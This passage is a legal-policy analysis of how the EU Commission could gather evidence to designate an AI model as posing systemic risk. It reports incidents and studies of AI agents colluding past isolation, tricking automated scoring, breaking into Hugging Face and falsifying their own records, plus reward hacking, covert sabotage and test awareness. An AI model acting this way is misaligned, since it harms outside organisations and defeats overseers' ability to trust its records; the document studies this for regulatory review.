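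Suspicious reasoning in a model's transcripts is therefore stronger evidence than its absence. If a model writes that it will hide a change and then hides it, the text and the act support each other, and a court could rely on them. A clean transcript proves little, which is mainly a problem for a provider that relies on clean transcripts to claim an exception. Only the provider knows whether its training penalised certain kinds of reasoning, so the Commission should ask before giving clean transcripts any weight.

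### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its premises for six days, which resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realised that some of the software flaws could not be exploited. The agents began looking for ways to trick the automated scoring, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though they recognised that this was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts that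 the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

An incident like this largely defeats the argument that the risk is hypothetical. *Pfizer* forbids an authority to act on "mere conjecture", and a break-in at a real company is not conjecture. It was not the only incident. Constantin reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both companies had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests at the UK AI Security Institute.

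Turning an incident into a rate is harder. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that communicated with one another, but OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 3.5% joined the attack. The 700 also did not decide independently. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and when METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to that agent. This is an extreme case of the problem of correlated runs, and for some purposes the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

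### Cause, version and safeguards

A provider would next ask whether the model or the circumstances caused the incident. The impossible tasks and the contact between agents evidently both played a part. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much such contact can matter. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

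A provider could use these figures to argue that its model behaves well when a customer runs a single copy. The Commission could answer that customers increasingly run agents in teams. Teammates' influence also explains only some of the cheating. In Vaid's study, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work, if they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

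Tying the evidence to a particular model version may be more difficult. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a "highly-persistent internal model" that OpenAI used only for research. To designate one of them, the Commission would have to show what the agents running on that model did. Evidence about the group as a whole would not be enough, just as attending a meeting does not make a company responsible for everything that happened there. OpenAI could also point to any retraining since July.

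An incident also reflects both the model and the operator's safeguards. The attack shows that OpenAI's isolation failed in July. Depending on its controls, a customer running the same agents might have stopped them within minutes or never noticed them. Such evidence can still be useful, since Recital 110 treats a model's access to tools as relevant to risk, but the Commission would have to say whether it was relying on the model or the safeguards.

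According to The Decoder, METR thinks an incident investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

#### How reliable is the investigation itself?

The six-day investigation answered some of these questions, but METR acknowledges its limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted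 free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also say that, while editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

Nearly all of these weaknesses favour OpenAI, so it could hardly use them to claim bias against it, but it could still challenge the accuracy of the evidence. If the Commission copied the figure of 700 attackers into a decision, it would be responsible for any mistake the AI agents had made in counting them. The Commission can request the original transcripts, and a court would expect it to have done so for any figure that mattered. The falsified passages are a good reason to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

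Most other incident records are weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and labels them "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe and about 41% as having done no real damage. Nobody knows how many times agents worked without incident, and a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one. The Commission could use such a collection to decide what to test, but not to show that one model is worse than another.

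METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In 5 of these, the deception could have gone undetected even if the user had looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A provider might cite that finding in its defence, although the falsified transcripts from July make it less reassuring.

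### Lessons from research on apes

The most thorough criticism of this kind of evidence comes from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines studies of "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

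A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which many researchers took as proof that apes could form new expressions. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same with another chimpanzee, Nim. When he analysed recordings of every session statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed soon afterwards.

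Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and a habit of describing outputs in terms of human motives. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "nothing else matters", then reported that it was willing to disable oversight. A provider's lawyer would say that the researchers had prompted the model much as Nim's trainers had prompted him.

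The criticism was fair in 2025, and it still applies to much of the evidence. A court that saw only a few alarming transcripts could not tell whether they were typical. But newer studies address parts of the criticism. Kouremetis varied only the instructions and counted every run. Vaid announced the experiments in advance and, in some of them, changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, which is about as clean a control as the field has produced. The UK Institute's own tests, a year after the critique, found unprompted cheating.

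The critics also did not claim that the models were safe. They wrote that existing methods did not allow strong claims "either way", so the paper does not help a provider that has to prove its model presents no systemic risk. It is much more useful to one contesting a designation under Article 52(4).

#### Does the model's motive matter?

When the agents at OpenAI discovered that they could communicate, one wrote "OH MY GOD!" Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and people write such things when they make a surprising discovery, so the exclamation should not be treated as evidence of excitement. Saying that a model "wanted", "lied" or "conspired" is a similar mistake, because it makes a claim about the model's inner state that no test has measured.

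The Commission can mostly avoid claims about a model's internal states. It could write that a model changed a file, omitted the change from its report, and disclosed it only when asked directly. Anyone can check these statements against the records, and the harm to the project is the same whatever went on inside the model.

Motive still matters because it affects whether the behaviour will happen again. If agents attacked Hugging Face only because they were trying to pass an impossible test, a model that answers customers' emails may never face a comparable situation. If they attacked because training had taught them to get results by any available means, the problem could appear in almost any use. The provider's training records and experiments that change one condition at a time are better evidence of which explanation is right than anything the agents wrote about themselves.

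### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is probably the hardest objection to answer, because it can affect both constructed scenarios and cheating tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the situation as fiction and do things it would not do to real people. Developers now regard the problem as routine. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

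In the sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while the models from other companies did so in no more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of its other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the difference is not statistically significant.

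Google could argue that the only model that repeatedly committed covert sabotage also suspected a test most often, so it may have been role-playing. The Commission could reply that the sabotage was about as common when the model stated no suspicion. Neither argument is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The researchers acknowledge that selecting transcripts with no stated suspicion does not rule out subtler forms of awareness, and Google's own training run shows how easily something can disappear from written reasoning.

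A court would expect the Commission to show that it had considered this problem, but not to solve it. Like the clumping of particles in the titanium dioxide case, evaluation awareness is known to experts and could change the meaning of the central result, though nobody is sure by how much. A decision that relied on a constructed scenario and did not mention evaluation awareness would have the same gap as the expert committee's opinion in that case.

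The Commission can answer in part by citing the July incident, in which agents attacked a real company even though they knew they were in an evaluation and wrote at length about how OpenAI would score it. A model's behaviour may be unrepresentative when it is aware of a test, but that behaviour can still cause harm if the model can reach the outside world.

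## What would a decision built to survive review contain?

The Commission should write down the legal finding it wants to make before it runs any tests, and then collect evidence for each part of that finding. AI evaluators have published several standards that would help, but these were written for company reports and outside assessments, so the Commission would have to fill some gaps itself.

### Standards the Commission could borrow

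*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for the reports that AI companies publish about their models. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during a test, the elicitation methods and the statistical uncertainty. Under the standard, companies should also report which results would have disproved their conclusions, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. STREAM applies only to benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It covers only how well a company describes a test, so a bad test could meet every criterion.

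AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. The Forum's conditions also cover recusal and pay that depends on the findings, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). AEF-1 does not cover how evaluators get such access to a model or keep it for later tests.

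AEF-1 is also more lenient than the Commission's rules about payments from companies. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and follows it, asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and discloses the payments. Such a contract counts against an evaluator's independence under the Commission's regulation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) may carry the most weight in court because the EU belongs to the network. It covers test plans, elicitation, records and automated grading. But it excludes tests of AI agents, propensity tests and the interpretation of results, where a designation based on alignment evidence would most need guidance. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) adds advice on trials with people. None of these documents specifies how close two models' scores must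 be for their capabilities to count as equivalent.

### What belongs in the evidence file

#### The finding and the test plan

A usable finding might read: "The weights published on 12 January 2027 have capabilities in hacking and in long software tasks equivalent to those of the most advanced models." This identifies the version, the abilities and the comparison without mentioning misalignment. The Commission should then go through all seven Annex XIII criteria, including those that count against designation, such as a modest amount of training computation.

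The test plan comes next. The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before they start working with the model. The plan should fix the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring, the comparison models and the equivalence margin. It should also specify which results would lead the Commission to drop the case. If something unexpected turns up, evaluators can run additional tests, but they should label them as unplanned.

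#### Comparison, elicitation and uncertainty

The Commission should compare the model with several leading models from different developers and explain why it chose them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring every model the same way, but accepts that prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A fair comparison therefore requires evaluators to put similar effort into each model. The file should record every setting they tried and rejected, for the leading models as well as the contested one.

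Evaluators also have to keep the tasks they use to improve their prompts separate from those they use for the final score. The network calls mixing them "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to improve prompts and 20–30% for the final score.

The Commission could lose its case because of that split. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, the contested model scores 2 points below a leading one, and each model solves some tasks that the other does not.

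| Tasks in the final test | Solved only by the leading model | Solved only by the contested model | 95% interval for the contested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 7% | 4.5 points behind to 0.5 ahead |
| 250 | 9% | 7% | 7 points behind to 3 ahead |

With a margin of 5 points, the test with 1,000 tasks shows equivalence and the test with 250 does not. The network accepts that a large set of tasks doesn't need as large a share for tuning. The Commission could therefore tune on 300 tasks and keep 1,000 for the final test. That would require 1,300 tasks, and Irregular's FrontierCyber has only 226, so the Commission would have to pay for many new tasks or justify a wider margin.

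#### Contrary evidence and a second team

The Commission should ask the provider, other evaluators and the network's members for results that point against designation, and record these requests even if they produce nothing. It could also appoint a few officials to argue the provider's side internally. Its competition department introduced such panels after losing several merger cases in 2002.

A second team should then repeat the main tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists successful reproduction by independent third parties as one way to show that results are reproducible. The AI Office could repeat some of the tests itself, since Adan and colleagues report that it ran tests in a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK.

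In the same exercise, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and anyone who reused the grader would have repeated its mistakes. The second team should therefore rerun a sample of the original tasks to find errors in the setup, then add its own tasks and grading method.

#### Weight, disclosure and the exact version

The Commission should explain what each study contributes, what its main weakness is, and whether the finding would stand without it. Any study the finding depends on needs the most checking, as the titanium dioxide case showed.

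The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. If the Commission has to redact something, it should state whether the redaction affects the conclusions. SecureBio already does this, and the AI Office is asking experts whether reports on embedded evaluations should include such a statement.

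Finally, the file must tie every result to one version of the model. The Code generally uses "model" to cover many versions, but only a single version when it compares models. With an open-weight model, the evaluators can download the weights and record their hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. They should also record the software and settings used to run the model. According to the network, hosting companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save memory.

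### Two decisions about the same model

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60% of the compute threshold. The company publishes the weights on 12 January 2027. In March, the scientific panel adopts a qualified alert because it suspects that the model hacks as well as the leading models do and deceives its users. If the model's licence counts as free and open source, designation would also end its exemption from some of the Act's documentation duties.

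The Commission could respond with either of these decisions:

| | Deception decision | Capability decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model is seriously misaligned and therefore presents systemic risk | The model has equivalent capabilities in hacking and long software tasks |
| Main evidence | One laboratory's scenarios, in which the model deceived its operator in 12 of 20 runs | 250 new hacking tasks, on which the model is 2 points behind a leading model, and similar results on software tasks |
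| Comparison | Scores copied from other companies' reports | Three leading models, tested with similar effort, and a margin of 8 points fixed in advance |
| Other evidence | The provider's model report, which admits that the model sometimes gives false progress reports | Propensity tests by two teams, and logs of an incident in which an agent running the model broke into a supplier's server |
| Version tested | "Version 2", through a hosting company | The published weights, identified by their hash |
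| Hearing | A summary of the scenarios and ten working days to reply | The transcripts and scoring method, full access for outside experts, and 21 days to reply |

The 8-point margin is the difference between the best and worst of the three leading models, which the evaluators measured before testing the contested model. The 95% interval, from 7 points behind to 3 ahead, falls within that margin.

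#### Wrong legal ground

The provider would argue that Article 51 does not allow designation for misalignment, and would probably win this point against the deception decision. The Commission could reply that deceiving an operator takes skill, but it never tested whether the leading models deceive people at least as well under the same conditions.

The same argument has little force against the capability decision, because the finding would stand without the propensity tests. The provider would instead argue that equivalence in two fields is not enough if the model is well behind in biology and general knowledge, or that a model 2 points behind does not have equivalent capabilities. Both are questions of interpretation on which the Commission gets no deference.

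#### Manifest error

The deception decision has several serious gaps. Twenty runs of one laboratory's scenarios cannot show how often the model generally deceives people. The decision does not address whether the model could tell it was being tested, and the hosting company may have compressed the model.

The provider's report doesn't fill these gaps. McCaslin and colleagues found that many such reports give too little information about how the company ran its tests, and that some companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions. That requirement covers only models with systemic risk, so it's possible that no one outside the company has checked this report.

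The provider would challenge the capability decision's 8-point margin and its 250 tasks. The Commission can answer that it set the margin in advance and gave a reason for it, and that a second team got similar results with its own tasks. A judge might have preferred a 5-point margin, but cannot annul the decision for that reason alone.

#### Partial experts

If the laboratory behind the deception scenarios has a rival AI company as a client, the provider can argue that the laboratory's results are unreliable. That complaint would be much more serious if one of the laboratory's researchers had also drafted the panel's alert.

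The capability decision needs two teams, so the Commission has to find more people without conflicts of interest. The field is small. The Commission selected 20 organisations with relevant experience for its July workshop on external evaluators, and some evaluators have links to both the AI Office and AI companies. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office and has received model access and free usage from AI companies. The Commission could use one outside team and have AI Office staff do the replication. If neither team includes anyone who worked on the alert, the plea should fail.

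#### Hypothetical risk

The deception took place in a simulated office, and the laboratory did not show what harm would follow outside it. The provider can therefore reasonably argue that the risk is conjecture, at least for this model.

The capability decision does not depend on predicting a particular disaster, and it includes evidence of a real break-in. The provider would ask whether the customer had retrained the model before the break-in. If the hash of the customer's copy matches that of the published weights, the customer had not. If the customer had retrained it, the incident would show what people can make the model do by retraining it. That is still relevant because anyone can download the model, but the Commission would have to explain this in the decision.

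#### Denial of a hearing

In the deception decision, the provider received only a summary, so it could not check whether the laboratory had classified the 12 runs correctly. It might have found that in three of them the model had simply made a mistake. The provider needs to show only a slight chance that it could have defended itself better, so this plea would probably succeed too.

The provider would have much less to complain about under the capability decision, unless the Commission added new results after the hearing without disclosing them.

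#### Poor reasons

The deception decision doesn't explain how misalignment amounts to equivalent capabilities or how the Annex XIII criteria apply. The court could annul it for that even if the provider did not raise the point. The capability decision is safer as long as it contains the explanation itself. The Commission could not justify its choice of margin by relying on a technical report that the provider had never seen.

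#### The provider's best plea

Manifest error is the plea most likely to succeed against the deception decision, because it doesn't depend on whether the judges accept misalignment as a lawful ground. However, a ruling that misalignment is not a lawful ground would do the Commission more lasting damage.

The provider's best plea against the capability decision is that it rests on the wrong legal ground. Testing cannot settle whether two fields are enough or whether "equivalent" allows a small shortfall. The Commission would probably win, because Article 51(1)(b) would add little if a model had to match the leading models in everything. The Commission could reduce its risk of losing by testing more fields, but only if the model does well in them.

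### Time and staff

The deception decision might take eight weeks and about 12 person-weeks of work. The capability decision would take roughly half a year. The staff figures below are rough assumptions. The times for handling the alert and for the provider's reply follow the Commission's regulations, although the 21-day minimum for a reply formally applies only in fining cases.

| Stage | Weeks | Person-weeks |
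|---|---|---|
| Handling the alert | 2 | 4 |
| Writing the finding and test plan, choosing evaluators | 4 | 12 |
| First team's tests | 6 | 30 |
| Second team's tests | 4 | 16 |
| Analysis and contrary evidence | 3 | 12 |
| Provider's reply | 3 | 3 |
| Answering the reply and adopting the decision | 4 | 16 |
| Investigating the incident | Alongside the tests | 24 |
| Total | 26 | 117 |

That is about two and a quarter years of work for one person. If outsiders run both sets of tests, the AI Office's share is 71 person-weeks, or about 7% of what a unit of 40 people can do in half a year. The unit could manage one such case fairly easily, but ten at once would take more than two-thirds of its time.

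Six weeks for the first team is long by current standards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the longest evaluations take more than 20 business days. Open weights help because the evaluators do not have to negotiate access to the model's internals or return the model at the end. They would still need the provider's help to learn about the model's training data.

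The Commission could save about four weeks by having both teams work at the same time, though the second team would then have less chance to investigate odd results from the first. The Commission could also prepare before any alert arrives, since its regulation of July 2026 allows it to keep a standing list of experts and appoint them without a further selection procedure.

If time or staff ran short, the propensity tests should be dropped first. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out what matters for the decision. For a designation, that is the comparison with the leading models.

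### Would the evidence go stale?

By the time the Commission adopted the capability decision, the first team's results would be 14 weeks old. Their age would not matter for the contested model, because its published weights stay the same. If the provider released an improved version in the meantime, the Commission could still designate the tested version but would have to explain whether the decision covered the new one.

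Evidence that a model matches the leading models can go out of date within months. A file that showed equivalence with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 would have needed new tests in September, when OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on FrontierCyber.

The Commission should therefore keep the final tasks secret and run them on any important new model before it adopts the decision. Testing might take a week or two, since the tasks and scoring would already exist. The Commission must also show the new results to the provider and allow time for comments, or it will recreate the hearing problem it had avoided. The last four weeks of the timetable are just long enough for both.

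The new results might show that the contested model is now 20 points behind the best one. The Commission could argue that "the most advanced models" still include the three it used for comparison, but that argument becomes harder to defend with each new release. If the argument no longer holds, the Commission should drop the case, unless the contested model's reach would justify designation on its own.

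The deception decision would be ready before most of this could happen, so the Commission might be tempted to adopt it anyway. The provider would normally have to comply while the case was pending, but the Commission would probably lose the designation and any fine that depended on it.
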